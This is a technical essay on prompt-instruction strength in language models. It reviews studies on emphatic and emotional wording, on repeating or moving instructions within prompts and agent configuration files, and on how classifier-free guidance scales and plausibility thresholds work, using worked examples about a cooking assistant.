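Capitals are easier to study, since they add force without adding information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, included an emphatic version when they tested five ways of writing the same instructions. They used IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and put each prompt's constraints in the system prompt. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. These are its scores with ordinary decoding (the study also applied guidance to the same five versions):

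| Version | How it words the ban on commas | Strict accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List | "1. Your response must not contain any commas." | 63.8 |
| Emphatic | "DO NOT use any commas" | 62.6 |
| Structured | "1) Do not use any commas." | 62.5 |
| Concise | "No commas" | 57.6 |
| Sentences | "Your response must not contain any commas and must be…" | 56.8 |

The emphatic and structured versions give the cleanest comparison because their commands are nearly the same, with and without capitals. Their scores differ by 0.1 points, or one instruction out of the benchmark's 834. The list and the running sentences both use "must" for each constraint, yet the list scored seven points higher. For this model, layout mattered more than emphasis. The concise version also scored lower than the three best, perhaps because fragments like "No commas" are less clear than full commands.

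The paper's appendix numbers the list and sentence versions the opposite way round from its results table. The table is probably right, because the sample prompt for the main experiment is a list, and that experiment has the same 63.8% score that the table gives the list version. The result for capitals doesn't depend on which numbering is right.

Every version of the instruction in the test already used forceful words like "must", "exactly" or "obey", so the test can't show what happens as the wording strengthens from "please" to "must".

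Rewording an instruction can also easily drop part of it. In Dong and colleagues' example, the original prompt requires at least three highlighted sections, but the emphatic version requires only three section titles. An answer with three plain headings would obey the emphatic prompt but could still fail IFEval's check for highlighted text. The structured version has the same omission, so comparing it with the emphatic version is still fair. But a tester who builds a ladder should change a word or two in a fixed sentence, as in the ounces example, rather than write each rung from scratch.

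As with the toner experiment, there is no quality measure, since IFEval's checks cover only adherence.

### Emotional wording

Some people try to make an instruction more forceful by telling the model that they are desperate or angry. Research on this has mostly measured accuracy. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested encouraging, provocative and critical phrases on GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, all models from 2023 or earlier. One of the critical phrases was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." On nine hard reasoning tasks, each type of phrase raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points, depending on the model.

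Those averages depend heavily on a few tasks. For GPT-3.5, provocative phrases raised accuracy from 20% to 41% on a task that involves tracking seven objects as people swap them. On the other eight tasks, provocative phrases lowered average accuracy by about half a point, while encouraging phrases raised it by about two points.

Newer models seem to react less to emotional prompts. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence, such as "I am absolutely furious about this situation!", before questions from six benchmarks. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Most changes in accuracy were small, and no emotion helped consistently. Accuracy varied most on a benchmark about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

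Four models scored between 93.9% and 95.0% on GSM8K arithmetic questions without any emotional wording. Adding an emotional sentence before the question changed the score by at most half a point for three of them. The largest change was in the fourth, GPT-OSS, which dropped from 94.7% to 92.9% with an angry sentence. Scores fell more when the researchers also paraphrased the question, to between 1.3 and 7.8 points below the original. This is another reason to keep everything around the target instruction word for word the same.

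Zhao and colleagues also tested increasing levels of intensity, using medical exam questions. They compared "I am angry" with "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry", and did the same for five other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline at every level, declining slightly at most. Averaging may hide some larger effects on individual questions, though. A small program that learned to choose an emotion for each question did somewhat better than using the same emotion for every question did on average.

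These experiments measure quality but not adherence, since the emotional sentence doesn't ask the model to do anything. They suggest that mild emotional language in a prompt is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. They don't show whether "I'm begging you, include the ounces" would make a model include the ounces more often.

So none of the four studies yields an adherence-versus-quality curve. The tests of verbs and layouts measured adherence but not quality, and the tests of emotional language measured accuracy but not adherence. Their results can't be combined into a curve because the studies used different models and instructions.

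### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Companies that make language models have moved away from recommending emphatic prompts. OpenAI once offered developers a sample prompt that began "You MUST plan extensively before each function call", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*. For web design with Claude 4, Anthropic suggested encouraging the model with "Don't hold back. Give it your all."

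Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current models, now contains the clearest warning about overreaction. Older models often failed to use a tool, such as a search function, when they should have, so developers wrote things like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, and with such wording they may use the tool when they shouldn't. Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead. The warning mentions only those two models, and Anthropic tells developers to re-check advice about a named model before applying it to another. The warning is therefore a good reason to test whether Claude Fable 5.2 overreacts, but not evidence that it does.

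Anthropic also recommends giving a reason instead of relying on emphasis alone. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an instruction explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The new version puts "never" in lower case and adds a reason, so even if it works better, a tester would need a third version to find out which change helped.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a model that now has successors, reserves "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgment, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends giving the model a rule for deciding. This fits the toner results, where strong and weak verbs differed mainly in whether they allowed exceptions, so wording that rules out exceptions is a poor choice for an instruction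 that needs them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, tells developers to revisit instructions like "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models. As with tools, an instruction strong enough to correct an old model may push a new one too far. The guide has no advice about capitals or "must".

Both companies still use strong words. In one sample prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it "MUST read the file before answering", and in one for GPT-6.2, OpenAI says the final answer "must always be fully self-contained". Neither rule has obvious exceptions. But another of Anthropic's samples includes "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", which is closer to a matter of taste.

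The guides give no measurements for this advice, but a developer can check it with a small sweep. Suppose an assistant should search the web for current prices. The developer could run the plain and emphatic wordings on 100 questions about prices and 100 that need no search, such as how long to boil an egg. Adherence is the share of price questions on which the assistant searches. Needless searches on the other 100 slow answers and cost money, so they count against quality. If "CRITICAL: You MUST" raised searches from 95 to 97 on the price questions and from 3 to 20 on the others, both wordings would be on the frontier, but most developers would keep the plain one.

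## Repeating or moving an instruction

A developer can also strengthen an instruction without rewording it, by repeating it or moving it within the prompt. For example, the cooking assistant's rule about ounces could appear after the user's question as well as in the system prompt. The rule still means the same thing, which avoids the main problem with emphatic wording. But the prompt gets longer or its parts change order, and either change can affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the instruction's strength.

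Position matters because most language models are causal, meaning each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. If the rule about ounces comes before a recipe, the model processes the recipe with access to the rule, but processes the rule without access to the recipe. If the rule comes last, the reverse is true. The answer can draw on the whole prompt in either case, but the model doesn't reprocess the earlier parts.

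An instruction also shares the model's attention with the rest of the text. Attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and the weights add up to one. A ten-word rule therefore tends to get a smaller share of the weight when a long document, several questions and the model's own answers follow it. A second copy can increase that share, and a copy near the end has less text between it and the answer.

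Repeating only the target instruction gives it more weight relative to the rest of the prompt. Restating it at every turn of a conversation does the same, and also keeps a copy close to the latest question. Repeating the whole prompt doesn't change the balance, because every part doubles, so only the targeted kinds of repetition count as strength settings for one instruction.

### Repeating the whole prompt

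The best-known results on repetition concern whole prompts. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on prompts that contained a question either once or twice in a row. They used five public benchmarks and two tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, which made ten tests per model and 70 in all.

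A comparison counted as a win or a loss when a McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.1. This test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. When models answered without reasoning, repetition had 47 wins and no losses. Chance alone would give about three or four of each.

The largest gains were on two tasks that the researchers designed to show the benefit of repetition. One asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. All seven models gained strongly on both tasks. If all 14 of these tests were wins, the public benchmarks produced 33 wins in 56 tests, which is still a strong result.

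Gains were also larger when the options came before the question. This fits the causal explanation, since the model then processes the options without the question as context. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause.

When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition had 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the question already appears twice. Repetition therefore helps less when a model reasons before it answers.

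An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024), found that repeating a question made no significant difference overall (p = 0.70). It tested five models on three reading-comprehension datasets, with each question included one, three or five times. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 were in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

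One difference is that Shaier and colleagues usually put the passage first and repeated only the question, so the model still read the passage without knowing the question. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passage, but this didn't help either. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini scored 56% that way and 58% with the question only at the end. The causal explanation would predict a gain here, so it can't fully account for the results.

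The type of task probably matters too. In another of their set-ups, the prompt was just a question with no passage, and repeating it raised the scores of GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 by at most a point. Repeating a question doesn't give a model a fact it lacks, such as a film's release date, but counting to the 25th name is easier if the model already knows which name it needs.

The studies also used different statistical tests. Shaier and colleagues pooled every model, dataset and set-up into one test, so one model's losses can cancel another's gains. Without a passage, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 24% to 30% on one dataset with five copies, and it also improved on the other two. A six-point gain on 500 questions would probably have counted as a win under Leviathan and colleagues' rule, but it was the largest gain in the study and may be partly luck.

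### Repeating only the target instruction

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, measured both adherence and quality while varying the number and position of copies. Seven open models answered 300 multiple-choice medical questions. The target instruction told them to work under eight headings, from the facts of the case to a final answer, and not to choose an answer before the third heading. Lavrenko put it in the system message, before the question, after the question, or in any combination of these. A program checked whether each response completed all eight parts:

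| Where the instruction appears | Responses that pass all eight checks (%) | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (not scored) | 60.9 |
| System message | 88.8 | 60.4 |
| Before the question | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| After the question | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| System message and before | 91.5 | 60.3 |
| System message and after | 94.5 | 60.6 |
| Before and after | 93.5 | 59.7 |
| All three | 93.2 | 60.1 |

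On average, adding a second copy of the instruction raised the pass rate from 90.2% to 93.2% and left accuracy at 60.2%. A third copy brought no further gain. Position mattered about as much as the number of copies. Adding a copy after the question gained 5.7 points when the other copy was in the system message, but only 0.9 when the other copy was just before the question. A single copy before the question did better than two copies, one in the system message and one before the question.

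On these two measures, putting the instruction both in the system message and after the question dominates every other setting that includes the instruction. But Lavrenko also counted responses that chose an answer too early, which the instruction forbids. These rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. So repetition made the models complete more of the eight parts but also answer too early more often. With early answers as a third measure, the two-copy setting no longer dominates the single-copy ones.

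The gain may also be hard for a reader to see. Without knowing which was which, Lavrenko compared 30 pairs of responses in which the program had failed the one-copy response and passed the two-copy response. The two-copy response looked better in 10 pairs and equally good in the other 20. A three-point gain on the program's checks could still matter if other software has to read the response.

Lavrenko also added a second copy to a system that automatically edits medical answers. For one kind of sudden hearing loss, the share of answers that mentioned steroids, the intended treatment, rose from 84.2% to 97.1%. But for another kind of hearing loss, the share that kept to the right diagnosis fell from 78.6% to 73.8%. A sweep that tested only the first kind would have missed this drop.

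*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reported much larger gains from a reminder. Three models had to follow a formatting rule while solving other problems. With five arithmetic problems, they followed it 67% to 72% of the time when the rule had ordinary wording, and 93% to 100% of the time when the prompt opened with "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION:" and ended with a reminder to follow the formatting instructions above.

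The comparison changes more than the label and the reminder, though. In the ordinary version, the rule was part of a separate task, such as writing an essay, which the model had to do as well as the arithmetic. The reminder version dropped that task. Some of the gain could come from the lighter workload, and some from the label in capitals.

Mittal also found that quality fell. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models scored 6 to 10 points lower with the rule and the reminder than with no rule. This drop is the combined effect of both, so we don't know how much the reminder added to it.

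How much a reminder can help may depend on the type of rule. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem to the ordinary prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with rules about how to end the answer fell by 50 points, while its compliance with rules against using certain words held up. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the result of repeating a rule against a certain word may not apply to a rule requiring a closing line.

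### Moving an instruction to another message

Chat software divides a prompt into messages, each marked with a role such as system or user, and the role can matter even when the order of the text doesn't change. Mu and colleagues tested this with the two versions of System-IFEval, both of which put the constraints just before the task. These are the percentages of prompts on which models from 2024 followed every constraint under strict scoring:

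| Model | Constraints in the system message | Constraints at the start of the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.6 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0 | 86.4 |

The 95% interval around Llama 3.1 8B's 66.6% is 62.3% to 70.9%, so its 11-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini's 2.4-point gap could be due to chance.

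Training can reverse the gap. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned an older Llama model on examples based on real system prompts, and it then did better with the constraints in the system message (59.6%) than in the user's message (56.0%). We therefore can't infer from these results which position works better for a current model.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested conflicting instructions, such as two different rules for naming the fields in a file. They ran 14 open models, most with reasoning both on and off. When the two rules were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only responses that followed one of the rules. When the rules were in separate messages, the models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Moving a rule later can therefore make models less likely to follow it within a message but more likely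 to follow it across messages, at least when another rule contradicts it.

They also compared putting an operator's policy in the real system message with putting the same text in a user message labelled as the operator's policy. In both cases, the policy came first in the prompt. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. Most of Mu and colleagues' results go in the same direction, although their constraints didn't conflict with anything.

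A tester who wants to measure position should therefore keep the instruction in the same message. Moving the ounces rule from the system prompt to the end of the user's message changes both its role and its position, and the result won't show which mattered.

Position may also have a small effect compared with wording. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models followed a set procedure when handling files. Differences in wording explained 36% of the variation in compliance, while differences in position explained 9%. Those shares depend on which wordings and positions Shin chose, and one of the four "positions" was repetition of the instruction.

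### Instructions around a long document

Position can matter far more when there is a lot of other text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid an arithmetic problem among about 8,000 tokens of other material. They put it at the end, in the middle, twice in the middle, or in the middle and again at the end. These are the percentages of 50 problems that four models from 2026 solved when the surrounding text consisted of other unanswered problems:

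| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |

A second copy of the problem in the middle raised accuracy by 4 to 24 points, but a copy at the end restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Placing the problem only at the end worked just as well, so the benefit came from the extra copy's position rather than from repetition. The recovery was less complete with longer text. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models tested with a copy at each place still scored 10 and 12 points below their results with the problem only at the end.

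These figures probably overstate the effect on a rule about ounces, because the target problem sat among others of the same kind and a model could easily solve the wrong one. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. A copy at the end helps show which problem to solve, but a recipe contains no other rules about ounces that a model could follow by mistake.

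Other studies suggest putting the request close to where the model needs it. *LongReason* (2025) compared putting a question before a long background text with putting it after. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with the question first, and so did GPT-4o once the text was long enough. *MGAL* (2026) had models fill blanks throughout a document and moved the only copy of the instructions to different places in it. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for those further away.

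The end of the prompt isn't always the best place for an instruction, however. In preliminary tests for *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026), which is about correcting machine translations, models often overlooked the task when the document came first, and some copied out the whole document instead. The researchers therefore put the document last.

None of these studies compared placing the same style or format rule before a long document, after it, and both before and after it. They mostly moved questions or whole tasks, and losing track of a question is a different failure from forgetting an instruction to use ounces.

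### Position in a coding agent's configuration file

A coding agent is a model that reads and edits a software project by itself, and developers often give it standing instructions in a configuration file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether the layout of these files affects how well the agent follows them. The target instruction was for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". In sessions without a configuration file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment.

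The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions in total. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| File length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position in a 250-line file | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
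| Number of files | One, two, or two plus files for individual folders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the four features had a statistically significant effect, nor did the three combinations McMillan tested. McMillan also found evidence that file length and contradiction have little or no effect. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction.

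The evidence on position is weaker. In McMillan's study, compliance was 5.9 points lower at the bottom of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of about six points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to about 12 points. The data therefore don't support McMillan's conclusion that effects above about six points are ruled out. The same problem applies to the number of files, where the largest drop was 6.5 points. The study doesn't show that position makes no difference.

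A 250-line file is also short, at roughly two to three thousand tokens. The agent reads and writes much more text during a session, so moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom only slightly changes its distance from the later code.

Compliance differed more between tasks and within sessions. It was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, compliance would fall from 80% to about 69% after ten more functions. But the decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline.

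McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. If the decline is real, developers have a reason to restate a rule during a session instead of moving it around the file. McMillan recommends this but didn't test it.

The study also measured quality as the share of the project's automated tests that the finished code passed. Once McMillan accounted for the task, he found no detectable relationship between compliance and quality. This is unsurprising, since a comment doesn't change what code does. A rule that required a different way of writing the functions could well lower quality.

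### A grid of repetitions by position

Suppose users of the cooking assistant paste in a long recipe and ask the assistant to adapt it. The developer's software can insert "You must give every weight in ounces as well as grams" before the recipe, after it, or both. To test repetition and position together, the tester tries zero, one or two copies in each place, all within the user's message. The system prompt stays the same and doesn't mention ounces. That makes nine settings, or 1,800 answers with 200 recipes. These results are invented, with the percentage of answers that give ounces throughout, followed by the percentage with correct weights:

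| | No copy after | One copy after | Two copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy before | 12 / 91 | 84 / 90 | 85 / 88 |
| One copy before | 78 / 91 | 91 / 90 | 92 / 87 |
| Two copies before | 82 / 90 | 91 / 89 | 92 / 85 |

The grid shows that adherence depends on where the copies are placed as well as how many there are. Moving a single copy from before the recipe to after it raises adherence by six points. Two copies give 82% adherence if both come before the recipe, 85% if both come after it, and 91% if there is one on each side. A tester who tried only a second copy before the recipe would see a four-point gain and might give up on repetition.

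Putting one copy of the instruction on each side of the recipe dominates four of the other settings. Two more settings are on the frontier: one copy before the recipe, which has slightly better accuracy, and one copy before and two after, which has slightly better adherence. Some of these differences are only a point or two, which could easily be noise with 200 recipes.

Each extra copy also makes the prompt longer, and length can affect adherence by itself. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions to include something an exact number of times. Across nine models, a longer version of the same instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target to a later position lowered it by 18.2 points. Added length could therefore hide a real benefit of repetition or create a false one.

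To control for this, the tester can give every prompt four slots, two before the recipe and two after it. Each slot holds either the rule or a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "Our recipes come from home cooks in more than thirty countries." All nine prompts are then equally long, and the recipe stays in the same place. The tester should measure length in tokens, not words, because two sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

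The neutral sentences might have an effect of their own, so it helps to run a few settings without them too. If a prompt with one copy of the instruction scores 78% with neutral sentences and 83% without, the neutral sentences are lowering adherence. Nobody would include them in a real product, so the final choice should be based on the prompts without them.

Another useful control is to repeat the whole prompt, including the recipe. If this raises adherence as much as repeating the rule alone does, the gain may come from the model processing everything twice rather than giving the rule more weight.

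Repeating an instruction can also make answers longer. In Lavrenko's experiment, a second copy of the instruction made the part of the response before the provisional answer 7.5% longer. That part also repeated more of the question's distinctive vocabulary, by 1.4 percentage points, but the difference was only 0.4 points when responses of similar length were compared. Longer answers could instead lower adherence to the ounces rule, because an answer that lists more weights has more chances to miss one. The tester should therefore record each answer's length and number of weights at every setting.

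## Guidance scales: how the calculation works

Guidance changes the calculation that picks each token, whereas rewording, repeating or moving an instruction changes the text that the model reads. With guidance, the instruction therefore keeps its exact meaning, and the prompt doesn't get longer. Guidance also allows very small steps, such as raising the guidance scale from 1.1 to 1.2, while a developer who repeats the rule about ounces can only add whole copies.

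Guidance compares the same model's predictions under two prompts. One contains the target instruction, and the other is a baseline, which in the simplest case is the same prompt without that instruction. If the instruction asks for warmth, guidance further raises the probability of the tokens that the instruction makes more likely.

### One decoding step

To pick each new token, the software goes through six steps:

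1. Run the model on the prompt with the target instruction, followed by the answer so far, to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Run the model on the baseline prompt, followed by the same answer so far, to get a second set of logits.
3. For each token, subtract the baseline logit from the prompted logit.
4. Multiply the difference by γ.
5. Add the result to the baseline logit.
6. Turn the new logits into probabilities, pick a token, and add it to the answer in both runs.

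As a formula, steps 3 to 5 are:

guided logit = baseline logit + γ × (prompted logit − baseline logit)

At γ = 1 the baseline logits cancel out, which leaves ordinary decoding. At γ = 0 only the baseline is left, as if the developer had never written the instruction. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the instruction, and values above 1 strengthen it.

Both runs continue the same answer. In the pseudocode from Kornblith (2023) for a model that writes image captions, the program calls the model twice on the same list of tokens, once with the image and once with zeros in its place. For a chatbot, this probably makes guidance strongest at the start of an answer. Once the answer begins "What a lovely dinner", the baseline run also gives warm words a higher probability, so there is a smaller difference between the runs to multiply.

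The scale can also change during generation, in which case one number can't describe the strength of the run. *Muse* (2023) presents an image generator that predicts pictures as tokens and raises the scale steadily as it generates them, so that the early tokens can vary more.

The same calculation can be written with probabilities. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that run. Multiplying a logarithm by γ raises the probability to the power γ, and subtracting logarithms divides the probabilities. If p is a token's prompted probability and q its baseline probability, then:

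guided probability ∝ p^γ ÷ q^(γ − 1)

The symbol ∝ means the software still has to divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The equivalent form p × (p ÷ q)^(γ − 1) is easier to calculate by hand. It multiplies the prompted probability, p, by the ratio p ÷ q once for γ = 2 or twice for γ = 3.

### A worked example

Suppose the cooking assistant is about to write the first word of its answer about rice, and that its vocabulary has only four tokens. The target instruction is "Be warm and encouraging", and the baseline prompt leaves it out. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented, and the rest follow from the formula:

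| Token | Prompted (γ = 1) | Baseline (γ = 0) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You" | 50% | 60% | 37% | 17% | 0.3% |
| B: "What" | 30% | 10% | 42% | 37% | 3% |
| C: "For" | 19% | 29.99% | 12% | 5% | 0.1% |
| D: "Sunshine" | 1% | 0.01% | 8% | 41% | 97% |

The developer would want guidance to favour B, since it could begin "What a lovely dinner you have planned!" The instruction triples B's probability, and at γ = 1.5 B overtakes A. D is an odd way to start an answer about rice, and even with the instruction the model gives it only a 1% chance. But that is 100 times its baseline probability, and guidance boosts a token more when this ratio is higher.

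At γ = 2, B scores 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 and D scores 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is 41% of the four scores' total of 2.44. At γ = 3, the calculation multiplies by the ratio twice, so D scores 100 and the other three together score about 3. The multiplication that favours B therefore ruins the answer if γ is high enough.

The change is more abrupt if the software always picks the most likely token, as it did in Dong and colleagues' experiments. A is the most likely token until γ reaches about 1.4, B from there until about 1.97, and D after that. Raising the scale from 1 to 1.3 would not change this word, while raising it from 1.9 to 2 would replace "What" with "Sunshine". A smooth curve over hundreds of questions can hide many jumps like this, each at a different scale.

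Real models have produced tokens like D. In *Classifier-Free Guidance for LLMs Performance Enhancing* (2024), Roman S gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the start of a list of "extremely polite and friendly" answers to "How are you doing?" The baseline prompt asked for very rude ones. At a scale of 5, GPT-2 wrote "smile" over and over. The prompted probability of "smile" as the first word was only 0.04%, and more than 300 tokens were more likely, but its baseline probability was about sixteen times lower.

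### Barring implausible tokens

The usual remedy is a plausibility threshold, which comes from a related method. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) favoured tokens that were relatively more likely under a large model than under a small one. In one example, "1961" was a correct continuation with a probability of 10% under the large model, but the nonsensical "NetMessage" scored highest because its probability was 3 in a billion under the large model and far less under the small one.

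Li and colleagues therefore barred every token whose probability under the large model was less than a tenth of the top token's. Mu and colleagues added the same rule to guidance, with the prompted run in place of the large model. In the rice example the top prompted probability is 50%, so the cut-off is 5%, which removes D and keeps the rest:

| Token | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
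| A: "You" | 51% | 40% | 29% | 11% |
| B: "What" | 30% | 46% | 63% | 86% |
| C: "For" | 19% | 13% | 8% | 2% |

Now B keeps gaining as the scale rises, which is the intended effect.

The rule also stops guidance from affecting the choice when one token is almost certain to come next. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models' software splits into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score from comparing them was close to zero, below some bad continuations. With the threshold, "orn" is the only token left, so the software picks it.

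The threshold has to use the prompted probabilities. Mu and colleagues' formula for the threshold omits the prompt, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the prompted model. Using the baseline probabilities instead would exclude the tokens that the instruction had made newly likely. If "What" had a prompted probability of 30% but a baseline probability of only 1%, it could then never appear.

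A threshold can limit adherence even when it works as intended. Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to decline questions that aren't about cooking. A user asks about physics, and the model gives 90% probability to a token that starts an answer and 5% to one that starts a refusal. The cut-off is 9%, so the refusal can't begin with that token at any guidance scale. Without the threshold, strong guidance might have produced the refusal. Two sweeps over the same values of γ can therefore give different results if their thresholds differ.

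The threshold also changes the results at γ = 1, where it cuts D's probability from 1% to zero. In a real vocabulary, thousands of unlikely tokens can have a combined probability much higher than 1%, so the threshold might improve sampled text even without guidance. A tester who applies the threshold only above γ = 1 would wrongly attribute that improvement to guidance.

Cut-offs applied to the final probabilities can't replace the plausibility threshold. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for a widely used library that runs language models, describes a setting called min_p, which also removes tokens that are too unlikely compared with the top one. If the software applies min_p after guidance, it can have the opposite effect. At γ = 3 and without a plausibility threshold, D has 97%, so a min_p of 0.1 would remove A, B and C and leave only D, "Sunshine".

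Roman S proposes a different repair, applying the formula to the probabilities instead of their logarithms. In the rice example at γ = 3, B would then score 0.10 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.7 and D about 0.03. The repair worked in the GPT-2 test, which always picked the top token. It would fail with random sampling because the library treats the new scores as logits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and nearly all the others would have logits of roughly zero, so B's logit of 0.7 would give it a chance of about 1 in 25,000.

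### Two ways to count the scale

Researchers write the guidance formula in two ways, and the same number means a different strength in each. Dong and colleagues start from the prompted logit instead of the baseline logit, and call the strength α:

guided logit = prompted logit + α × (prompted logit − baseline logit)

On this scale, ordinary decoding is at α = 0 and γ = 1 + α, so the paper's three settings of α = 0, 1 and 2 correspond to γ = 1, 2 and 3. Mu and colleagues use α for the plausibility threshold, so "α = 0.1" is a cut-off in their paper but a weak guidance setting in this one.

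| Source | Name of the scale | Ordinary decoding | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | γ | 1 | None needed |
| Dong and colleagues | α | 0 | γ = 1 + α |
| *Muse* | t | 0 | γ = 1 + t |
| *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* | λ | 0 | γ = 1 + λ |

Mistaking one scale for the other shifts every point on a curve sideways by one but keeps the curve's shape, so the curve doesn't look wrong. If adherence peaked at α = 1 and a reader mistook this for γ = 1, ordinary decoding would seem to be the best setting. An error of one matters more for text than for images because the useful range of scales is smaller. In the rice example without a threshold, it is the difference between 41% and 97% for "Sunshine".

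Software can cause the same mistake. Hugging Face's *Guiders*, which documents the company's library for image generators, gives both formulas, and the library has a switch between them. The default scale of 7.5 means γ = 7.5 with the switch off and γ = 8.5 with it on. In the company's text library, a scale of 1 means no guidance, and only values above 1 have an effect. A developer who copied α = 0.5 or α = 1 from Dong and colleagues into that library would get ordinary decoding and might conclude that guidance does nothing.

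A quick test is to set the scale to 1, always pick the top token, and compare the output with ordinary decoding. If the outputs match on a range of prompts, the software is probably using γ. Setting the scale to 0 is a less reliable test, because a library that ignores values below 1 will also give ordinary output at 0.

### Choosing the baseline prompt

Guidance amplifies every difference between the two prompts, whether or not the developer meant to amplify it. The choice of baseline therefore decides what the scale controls:

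| Baseline prompt | What guidance amplifies |
|---|---|
| Completely empty | The system prompt and the user's question |
| The user's question only | The whole system prompt |
| The full prompt without the target instruction | The target instruction |
| A default system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant" | Whatever separates the developer's system prompt from the usual assistant |
| A negative prompt describing unwanted behaviour | The contrast between wanted and unwanted behaviour |

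Of the first two baselines, the completely empty one strengthens the question along with the system prompt, which might improve relevance for reasons unrelated to the instruction. The one that keeps the question in both prompts avoids this, but it still strengthens everything in the system prompt. For the cooking assistant, that would include both the request for warmth and the rule about ounces.

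Removing only the target instruction is the cleanest choice for a sweep. Mu and colleagues did something close to this in one test. Their system prompt describes a guessing game, gives the secret answer "submarine" and lists two rules, including one against repeating the answer. Their baseline keeps the game and the secret but drops both rules. If it had dropped the whole system prompt, guidance would also have favoured tokens connected with the game, possibly including "submarine".

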